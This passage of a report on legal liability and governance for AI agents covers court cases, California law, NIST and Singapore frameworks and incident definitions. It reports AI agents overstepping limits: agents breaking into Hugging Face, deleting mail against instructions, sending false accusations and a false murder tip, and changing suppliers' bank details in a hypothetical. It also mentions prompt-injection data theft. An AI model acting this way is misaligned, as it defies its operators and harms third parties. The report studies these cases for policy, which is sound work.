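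Business contracts may not specify who is answerable for an agent's errors. Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, describes an exercise in which senior executives worked through a simulated crisis caused by an agent. The mock company's contracts with its suppliers had no such clause. Since the organisers wrote the scenario, this doesn't show how common the gap is in real contracts. Where the clause is missing, the general law applies, and the firm that put the agent into use is usually the easiest party to sue.

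### The user agrees and the platform refuses

An agent can also do exactly what its user wants on a website whose owner objects to its presence. The leading US case concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. When Perplexity did not, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

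The older precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to favour Amazon. Users had let another company into their Facebook accounts, and the court held, according to the legal news site Mondaq, that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users shared their credentials. In March 2026, a district court applied similar reasoning and ordered Perplexity to stop. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, concludes that an agent may break the law on a site that prohibits it even when the user has agreed.

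An appeals court cancelled that order on August 4. Writing for the court, Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, found that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. The reasoning depended on how Comet works:

1. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
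3. The servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The browser carries them out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read "whoever" as a person or company, not a program. Because the law is mainly a criminal statute, judges must resolve real doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

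The appeals court found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon, so it didn't decide whether a user's permission outweighs a platform's refusal. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as under tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

The result may be different for an agent that runs on its provider's machines. Dana's OpenClaw agent works from her office computer, much as Comet works from its user's computer. When a hosted agent uses a remote browser, the provider's computers connect to the shop. Smith expressly left open the case where a company controls its assistant in a way that gives the company itself entry.

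Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left it in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes the new complaint as a move from hacking law to contract law.

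Amazon took similar action against Meta's assistant Muse at about the same time, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon from the assistant. From September 20, people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says the assistant can use passwords without seeing them.

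The wording of that notice matters to users because the appeals court had pointed out that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with customers. The ruling protected the agent's maker but left its users more exposed, because if the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be the one breaking its terms. Dana is very unlikely to go to prison for sending an agent shopping, but she could lose her account, along with its order history and any business that depends on it.

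### The defence that the AI acted alone

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Assembly Bill 316 added the section, which has been in force since January 1, 2026.

The word "used" in this rule also covers individuals such as Dana, although commentators, including Vogel, usually present the rule as one for companies. If her agent accuses a supplier of forgery, neither she nor the OpenClaw developers can use the defence that the agent came up with the accusation by itself.

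The section doesn't make anyone liable, however, and the supplier still has to prove every part of the claim. Defendants can present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much of the fault belongs to someone else. Dana could argue that nobody in her position would have expected an agent that sends delivery dates to start accusing people of crimes. That comes close to the prohibited argument that the AI did it, and courts will have to distinguish the two.

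California's attorney general has since made foreseeability central to a much larger case. On November 16, 2026, he sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws over the July attack in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

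No court has ruled on California's allegations against OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices it challenges. A win would therefore not establish that a private victim can recover losses. The case also concerns a developer's experiments rather than an agent working for a customer.

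The same kind of argument could still be made in ordinary cases, because it depends on what the company knew when it started the agents, not on what the agents decided. A client of Dana's could argue that reports of agents leaking files were easy to find when she connected hers. It becomes harder for anyone to claim surprise at these failures as they become better known.

Vogel reports that Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. Recklessness means ignoring a known risk, which is worse than carelessness, so the proposal would probably cover few users who made an honest mistake in their settings.

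### Is existing law enough?

Some scholars think courts can handle agents under existing rules. The legal scholar Jack Balkin holds that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI systems cause harm. In a 2024 essay, he and Ian Ayres describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions. Because software has no state of mind to examine, they argue that courts should apply objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind it responsible.

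The record so far gives this view a good deal of support. A 1999 statute already establishes that a program can form a contract, a small-claims tribunal readily held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer, and California removed the defence that an AI acted autonomously with only a few lines of legislation. The view also doesn't require a new theory of what AI is.

The weakness of relying on negligence is that it requires somebody to have been careless. Even if Dana chose sensible settings, the developers fixed every known fault, and the provider trained the model as well as anyone could, the agent can still send a client's file to the wrong person. Defenders of negligence can reply that the law has always left some accidents uncompensated, and that contracts fill many of the gaps. That is a reasonable answer to Dana, who chose to use an agent and benefits from it, but it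 is less satisfying for a supplier who had no say and loses customers because of a false accusation.

### Putting the cost on whoever can prevent the harm

A different approach focuses on prevention. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident losses should generally fall on the party who could have avoided them at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to do so. Under Section 10 of the electronic transactions law, for example, a side that skips an agreed check bears the loss because, according to the drafters, it was in the best position to avoid the error.

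The leaked file example shows how making the harness developer pay for leaks can improve on negligence. A list of approved recipients was worth 400 euros a year to Dana but would have cost her 2,000 to commission, so she wasn't careless to do without it. Suppose 10,000 firms are in the same position, and the developer could build the feature for all of them for 500,000 euros a year. That is 50 euros per firm for a precaution worth 400. A rule that looks only at Dana's conduct gives nobody a reason to supply it, but a developer that had to pay for the leaks would build it.

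But courts would need to know these costs, and they rarely do. The party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost also changes with the failure. Only the provider can retrain the model, while only Dana knows which of her clients are competitors. If developers paid for all losses, she would have less reason to restrict her agent's access. Supporters can answer that courts could divide the loss by each party's share of the fault, an option California's law expressly preserves. Dividing the loss works tolerably when all the parties are in court, but less well when one is an anonymous volunteer.

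### Liability without fault, and insurance

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that US courts treat the training and use of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes blasting with explosives. Developers would then pay for resulting harm even if they had been careful. He also suggests requiring them to carry insurance and allowing extra damages for risks too large to insure.

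The argument for making developers pay for all the harm their agents cause is that courts can't know every precaution a developer could have taken. In a negligence case, a court considers only the precautions that somebody can point to afterwards. A developer who has to pay for all the harm also has a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of yet, and to hold back a product when its remaining risk exceeds its benefit. Insurance makes it more likely that there is money to compensate victims.

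Weil's main concern is catastrophe, and his reasoning is less persuasive for wrong delivery dates and surplus folders. Those losses are small, the user could prevent many of them, and the people affected often have a contract. Strict liability could also drive out free software, because a project that earns nothing from its users can't raise its prices to cover claims. Its code would still be available to people who ignore the rules. A legislature could avoid much of this by applying strict liability only to companies that sell or operate agents commercially, as the EU has largely done for defective products. But Dana's OpenClaw agent might then fall outside the scheme.

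Insurers base prices on past losses, and they have few records of losses involving agents. Vogel cites a public record by the security firm Manifold that lists only 59 agent incidents since July 2025. Half took at least 70 days to come to light, and a security control detected only 11. Insurers have covered new risks before, with low limits, broad exclusions and conditions on how the customer behaves. An insurer that refused to cover agents with unrestricted access to payments might do more to change users' habits than a lawsuit years after the event. But if insurers base premiums on guesswork, they could reward the wrong precautions.

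### A company run by its agents

The most radical proposal would give agents their own legal form. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a scenario in which a household's AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself, consults other companies' models and sends cheaper agents to examine the router. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the plan.

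Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI systems themselves as lasting units with stable goals, so that penalties reach the one that caused the harm. They think the law will need both, because agents increasingly make decisions that no person reviews. If an agent can advance its goal by doing harm without telling anyone, punishing its owner may not change what it does, but a penalty that interferes with the goal might.

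Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued, but AI systems would run it. If Dana's agent worked through one, the arrangement would be roughly this:

1. Dana registers as the owner and puts some money into the A-corp.
2. The A-corp receives a unique digital certificate, which she gives to the agent that manages it.
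3. The manager passes narrower permissions to helper agents.
4. A contract or payment counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate.
5. If a helper leaks a client's file, the client can sue the A-corp, whose money and computing time are at stake.

The certificate provides thin identification because it leads to Dana. For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager would give access to these resources only to agents that share its aims, and would supervise them. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. The survivors would behave like single actors with consistent goals, and would try to avoid having to pay damages because that would leave them with less to spend.

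One objection is that this treats software as if it had desires and feared punishment. Arbel and colleagues reply that their case is purely practical and requires only that capable systems pursue goals and respond when an action makes those goals harder to reach, whether or not they experience anything. That answers the philosophical objection, but nobody has shown that the threat of a smaller budget would make Dana's agent, which works from text files and a model that other people trained, check an address more carefully. The prediction about which A-corps survive would also take time to come true, and victims would bear some of the losses from those that fail.

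An A-corp may also lack the money to pay a claim. Ordinary companies already let owners limit their losses, and Dana could put 500 euros into an A-corp that handles files worth 50,000. The client would then have a named, certified defendant that couldn't pay. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. For a client whose file leaked, compensation would again depend on whether Dana was careless, unless the law also required each A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance.

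## What do governments, standards bodies and employers require of those who delegate?

A court decides after an accident whether Dana was careful enough. Rules written in advance could define careful use: which credentials her agent may hold, what records she must keep, who supervises the agent and whom she must inform after a mistake. Governments, standards bodies and companies produced many such rules in 2026. Most of those written for agents are voluntary, and the binding ones cover few agents like hers.

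### Which duties are binding?

The European Union's AI Act has broad binding rules, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who may borrow money. An agent that sorts Dana's mail and pays her invoices is not high-risk. If she let it rank job applicants, her firm would probably have to assign a competent person to oversee it, keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the system's supplier and the authorities.

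These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's duties for deployers don't cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already covers Dana. A firm that handles personal data must protect it suitably and must normally tell the data protection authority within days if a leak puts people at risk. These duties apply whether an employee, an ordinary program or an agent sent the file to the wrong address. But the law covers only information about people, so it would not apply to a leaked price list for machine parts.

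In March 2026, China restricted the use of OpenClaw by state bodies and banks. Its industry ministry has advised deployers more generally to apply least privilege and not to give agents administrator rights. China's internet regulator also wants a central register where anyone can look up an agent's developer, abilities and compliance certificates. Such a register would help Dana's bank recognise the software, but it might not show that the software was working for Dana.

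The US government relies mostly on general powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission's authority to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry could matter to users if, for example, a company promised that its agent always asked before paying and the agent didn't. But the inquiry doesn't establish wrongdoing, and it concerns what companies owe consumers, so it gives Dana no duties.

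Binding rules are closer for US federal systems. NIST is drafting "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The consultancy IDMWORKS expects NIST to publish them in full in late 2026 or 2027, and says they will then be mandatory for organisations covered by the federal information security law and for cloud companies that serve the government. Private firms with no federal customers would not have to follow them.

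### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST noticed the problem early. On February 5, 2026, about ten weeks after the first version of OpenClaw appeared, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. They asked the public questions that are still largely open:

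- Should an agent's identity be permanent, or last for only one task?
- How can an organisation apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?
- How can a log tie an agent's action to the person who authorised it?

The proposed project would draw on OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, which many agents already use. It would also consider SCIM, a standard for automatically creating, changing and closing accounts across many systems. With SCIM, a company might close all of an agent's accounts when the employee responsible for it leaves. The project would produce a practice guide based on example systems that NIST's engineers build from commercial products.

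The project covers only agents inside organisations, where someone can control both the agents and the systems they reach. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first round and wrote that later rounds could cover agents belonging to individuals.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk by one of the paper's four authors, reports more than 600 formal responses. The number shows wide interest in industry but not how far the respondents agreed. Some of them sell the products that a new standard would require.

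NIST has since published guidance in smaller pieces. Its August post warned against old habits such as shared passwords. In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing access tokens to attackers. On October 27, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a NIST blog post by Booth and three colleagues (2026), added principles for the systems that keep track of agents' identities. These tenets have no legal force.

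In November, the demonstration project was still only planned. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a web page of the NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has released a summary of the responses and now takes comments on a rolling basis. Ten months after the concept paper, a company can apply NIST's general rules on accounts and tokens, but NIST has no finished guide to agent identity.

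The "SI" in the page's title stands for "Super Intelligence", the name a September executive order told federal agencies to use for AI. So the "SI agents" in recent US documents are ordinary AI agents, and the term doesn't imply that they are more capable than people.

### What counts as an incident?

Dana also needs to know which mistakes are serious enough to report. The most direct US guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST issued in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies note that the practices may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

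Much of the advice is standard computer security, such as limiting access to what the task needs and restricting network connections to an approved list. Other parts are specific to agents. Organisations should expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently, and should be able to stop an agent quickly. After an incident, they should preserve evidence, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

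NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break limits its operator stated or implied. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the definition excludes actions that either of them directed, even if the victim can't tell the difference. An event that could easily have become an incident is a "near-miss".

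| Event | Is it a control incident? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yue's agent deletes mail after she told it to wait | Probably | It broke an explicit limit, and nobody had asked for the deletions |
| Boyd's agent sends 500 unwanted messages | Probably | The agencies list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example |
| A hidden instruction makes Dana's agent send out her customer list | No | The attacker's instruction caused the action |
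| Dana's agent confuses two clients and sends one the other's file | Unclear | Nobody instructed it, but the mistake may not be "significant" |
| Dana's agent pays for brochures that never arrived | No | Dana asked for the payment |

Data theft through prompt injection is usually a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition, so a procedure for handling it already exists. The operator has to contain the agent after either a loss of control or an injection, but after an injection someone also has to find the attacker's text and warn others about it.

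Dana often can't tell which has happened, as with the wrong delivery date. If the duty to report depends on the cause, she may have to finish investigating before she knows which procedure applies.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordination with affected parties and recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but victims can't insist on either. Philadelphia's police waited almost twelve weeks to hear that a false murder tip had come from Claude, and voluntary guidance would not have entitled them to hear sooner.

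### Singapore's framework and a division of duties

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It recommends that organisations limit the risks in advance, make people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly.

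IMDA treats an agent's powers separately from its freedom to decide. An agent that pays bills by a fixed checklist has considerable power but little freedom, while the opposite is true of one that researches suppliers with read-only access. Dana could therefore reduce the danger by taking away a tool or by giving more detailed instructions, but only taking away a tool still protects her if the model doesn't follow her instructions.

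The framework describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person directs and approves every step. At the second, the person approves significant steps and can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may check its work afterwards. Dana's agent works at the third level for large invoices and at the fourth for bills under 300 euros.

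IMDA accepts that people can't watch every step when agents do a lot of work. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether human oversight still works. Few companies seem to do such audits, although they can be simple. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is one example. A firm could plant a harmless fake request among the real ones each month and count how many employees approve it.

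The framework also recommends giving each agent a traceable identity linked to an accountable person, according to *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The guidance isn't final. The responsible ministry, MDDI, calls it a "living document" in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and says that guidelines for testing agents will follow.

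A consensus report from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 also divides duties. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including researchers, officials and employees of the large AI companies.

| Who | Limiting access | Identifying the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | No separate duty | Give verifiable information about the model and announce important changes |
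| Agent developer | Tie permissions to the current task and check access before a tool runs | Build the login system and give agents proof of who authorised them |
| Deployer | Set limits for its own circumstances and require fresh approval outside them | Manage credentials and verify the agent again after it or its model changes |
| Cloud platform | Provide isolated environments with restricted files and network access | Tie credentials to those environments so that they don't work elsewhere |

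The contributors also want organisations to decide what happens to an agent's credentials when it keeps running after the session in which its user authorised it. The credentials could expire, pass to another person or require new authorisation. Any of these would be better than Dana's arrangement, in which the agent still has access because nobody has reviewed it since spring.

The division suits a company that rents an agent from a large provider. Dana's agent runs on her office computer, so no cloud platform can isolate it, and OpenClaw's developers can't see how she has configured it. She has to do both the deployer's work and the platform's. The contributors call their findings on agents exploratory and note that least privilege is not yet an enforceable rule, though many governments and companies recommend it.

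### How the main rules compare

The European and Singaporean rules and the US incident practices overlap more in what they require than in whom they cover.

| Rules | Whom they cover | Credentials | Records | Responsible person | Incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (binding, postponed) | Organisations that use high-risk systems | General cybersecurity requirements | Automatic logs for at least six months | A competent person oversees the system | Report serious ones |
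| EU data protection law (binding now) | Firms that handle personal data | Suitable security | A record of every data breach | The firm | Report leaks that put people at risk |
| US incident practices (voluntary) | Mainly developers and testers of capable agents | Only the access a task needs | Evidence for analysis | Staff ready to respond | Tell affected parties, the government and the public |
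| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Organisations that deploy agents | Minimum tools and data | Traceable actions | A person linked to each agent | Monitor agents continuously |

Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. A client who sues Dana's firm over a leaked file could cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful firm does. That argument would be stronger against a bank with a security department than against a firm of ten people.

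### What employers require

A company's own policy can be stricter than any of these frameworks, and it binds employees through their contracts. The usual recommendations resemble the rules for human staff. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) lists those promoted around an October SailPoint event, including a human owner for each agent, access granted only when the agent needs it, and controls outside the agent. SailPoint sells identity-management software, so the list shows what the industry recommends but not what employers have adopted.

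*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) uses an invented incident to explain the reasons for such a policy. A company in a hurry gives its purchasing agent an existing service account with broad powers. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has awarded contracts without competition and renewed others at outdated prices. It has also changed suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data, and the finance system approved the changes automatically.

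Bradshaw wants every agent to have a named sponsor, a bounded mandate, limited permissions, a declared degree of autonomy and an evidence trail that would hold up in an investigation. Limited permissions would have prevented the changes to bank details. With a named sponsor, the auditors would have known whom to ask, though naming one would not have prevented anything by itself. A sponsor who reviewed the orders might have found the problem within days. The evidence trail would have helped only afterwards, when the company had to work out which suppliers it owed money.

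A written policy also has to match how the company's accounts are set up. Suppose Dana requires each agent to have an owner, and her staff enter "finance team" in the register. If an agent misbehaves on a Friday evening, no specific person is responsible for responding. Naming a person is of little use if that person isn't authorized to revoke the agent's credentials. A short policy could avoid both problems by naming an owner and a deputy for each agent and giving each of them the power to stop it.

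### Is there a governance gap?

Some security specialists think the existing rules would be enough if people applied them. Hale (2026) argues for reframing familiar security ideas in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*. An industry group takes a related view, describing agents as an evolution of AI (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). In its August post, NIST likewise traced many of the problems to decades-old identity management failures.

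The incidents so far strongly support this side. Read-only access would have saved Yue's inbox, and a separate computer would have kept Mac's bank balances out of Slack. Neither precaution is new. The Singapore report also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. On this view, people already know what to do but don't do it, and they would ignore a new standard too.

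The opposing argument is that agents break the assumptions behind the old rules. Persona (2026), an identity verification company, told NIST that security practices often assume that whoever requests access can use human judgment about how much to request. An employee who needs one contract will usually not ask for the whole archive, partly because a colleague might ask why, but an agent may request everything that could be useful. Company account systems are also typically designed for one person per login, but Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* says that an agent may act for several people within one task and pass some of its permissions to other agents.

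Both companies sell services in this area and gain if customers believe that agents need something new, but other sources support the argument too. In its question about least privilege, NIST concedes that an organisation may not know in advance what an agent will need, and the research on revocation shows that withdrawing access across several companies remains a largely unsolved problem.

The two sides disagree mostly because they have different problems in mind. For login secrets, the old rules of not sharing passwords, using short-lived tokens and closing unused accounts are adequate. For permissions, the old principle is right, but software has to apply it to each task instead of once a year. No established rule settles whose permission counts, or how to withdraw it, when an agent serves twelve people with different rights or a chain of agents spans four companies.

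The claim of a governance gap also covers liability, where it is weakest because existing law usually lets an injured party sue someone, even if the lawsuit may fail. The claim is strongest on duties to keep records and report incidents, since no general rule in the EU or the US seems to require Dana to log what her agent does with invoices, name a supervisor for it or tell a supplier that an agent wrote a false accusation. She might have to do some of these things under a contract or because personal data leaked, but not because she delegated the work to an agent.

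Timing also supports the claim. Hundreds of thousands of people starred OpenClaw on GitHub within about three months, while the EU postponed its high-risk duties by at least 16 months and NIST's project was still at the planning stage. But slow rules aren't always worse. A binding standard from February 2026 might have required detailed controls for heartbeats, a feature OpenClaw had replaced by August. Duties that don't depend on the design, such as naming an owner and reporting harm to those affected, would have stayed useful for much longer.

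Deployers also depend on information that developers may not publish. Most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, for instance, had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. A company that buys one may have to run its own tests to find out whether it does so. A supplier who doesn't know that an agent wrote to him can't ask who is responsible for it.

### Why surveys don't measure the gap

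Many surveys bear on how many organisations lack rules for their agents, but they are weak evidence. *AI agents change the identity security question* (Burt, 2026), for instance, reports a plausible finding from Hypr, a company that sells identity security, that companies using agents have familiar access problems.

A survey's sponsor usually sells a remedy for the problem and may choose the questions. People who already worry about agents are more likely to answer. Respondents describe their whole organisation from memory, although many don't know the details, as Baron's survey showed. An answer such as "we have a policy" doesn't show whether any agent follows the policy. Surveys also count companies instead of agents, so they can't show what share of agents has no owner.

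Direct inspection is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a manager's memory. Zhu and colleagues audited ChatGPT and Claude connectors this way, though on a small scale. A similar study of the governance gap would randomly sample agents inside many companies and check whether each has a current owner, a current purpose and a log that separates its actions from a person's. No published study seems to have done this.

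### A personal agent in a work account

Most of this guidance assumes that an organisation chose the agent. Suppose instead that Tom, one of Dana's developers, runs his own OpenClaw agent at home and connects it to his work mailbox because he is tired of sorting messages. Dana doesn't know. The agent reads customers' letters, keeps notes about them on Tom's computer and sends the text to a model provider that the firm has no contract with.

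The rules and guidance don't fit Tom's case well. NIST's project leaves individuals' agents for later. The October incident practices are for organisations with highly capable agents. Singapore's framework includes advice for employees, but mainly about agents that their organisation has adopted. The EU's exemption for personal use may not cover Tom, because he uses the agent for work. The EU's strict duties don't apply either, because sorting mail is not a high-risk use.

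Data protection law applies to the customers' letters, but the authority would start with Dana's firm, which collected them. Tom saves an hour a day, while the firm bears most of the risk of an arrangement it never approved. He has little reason to tell Dana, particularly if he expects her to say no.

Dana's technical options depend on how Tom connected the agent. Many business mail services let an administrator block, or at least list, applications that employees try to connect through OAuth. If Tom gave the agent his password or copied a session cookie, the agent would not appear on the list. The OpenID Foundation group describes a wider mismatch between what people expect of identity systems for agents and what organisations have put in place. Tom may well assume the firm would notice and stop anything dangerous.

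A flat ban is easy to write and makes sense for a bank or a ministry, which can control its employees' computers. China's restrictions are bans of this kind. In a small firm, a ban may mainly lead employees to connect their agents in whatever way is hardest to detect. A better rule might let Tom use an agent if he registers it, connects it through OAuth with read-only access, and keeps customers' data off his home computer. The firm could also provide an approved agent that sorts mail, so he has no reason to use his own.

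Even that would not fully protect the customers, because Dana can't inspect Tom's computer or read his agent's memory files. If he leaves, she can close his mailbox within minutes, but the notes his agent made about her customers will stay on his machine until he deletes them.
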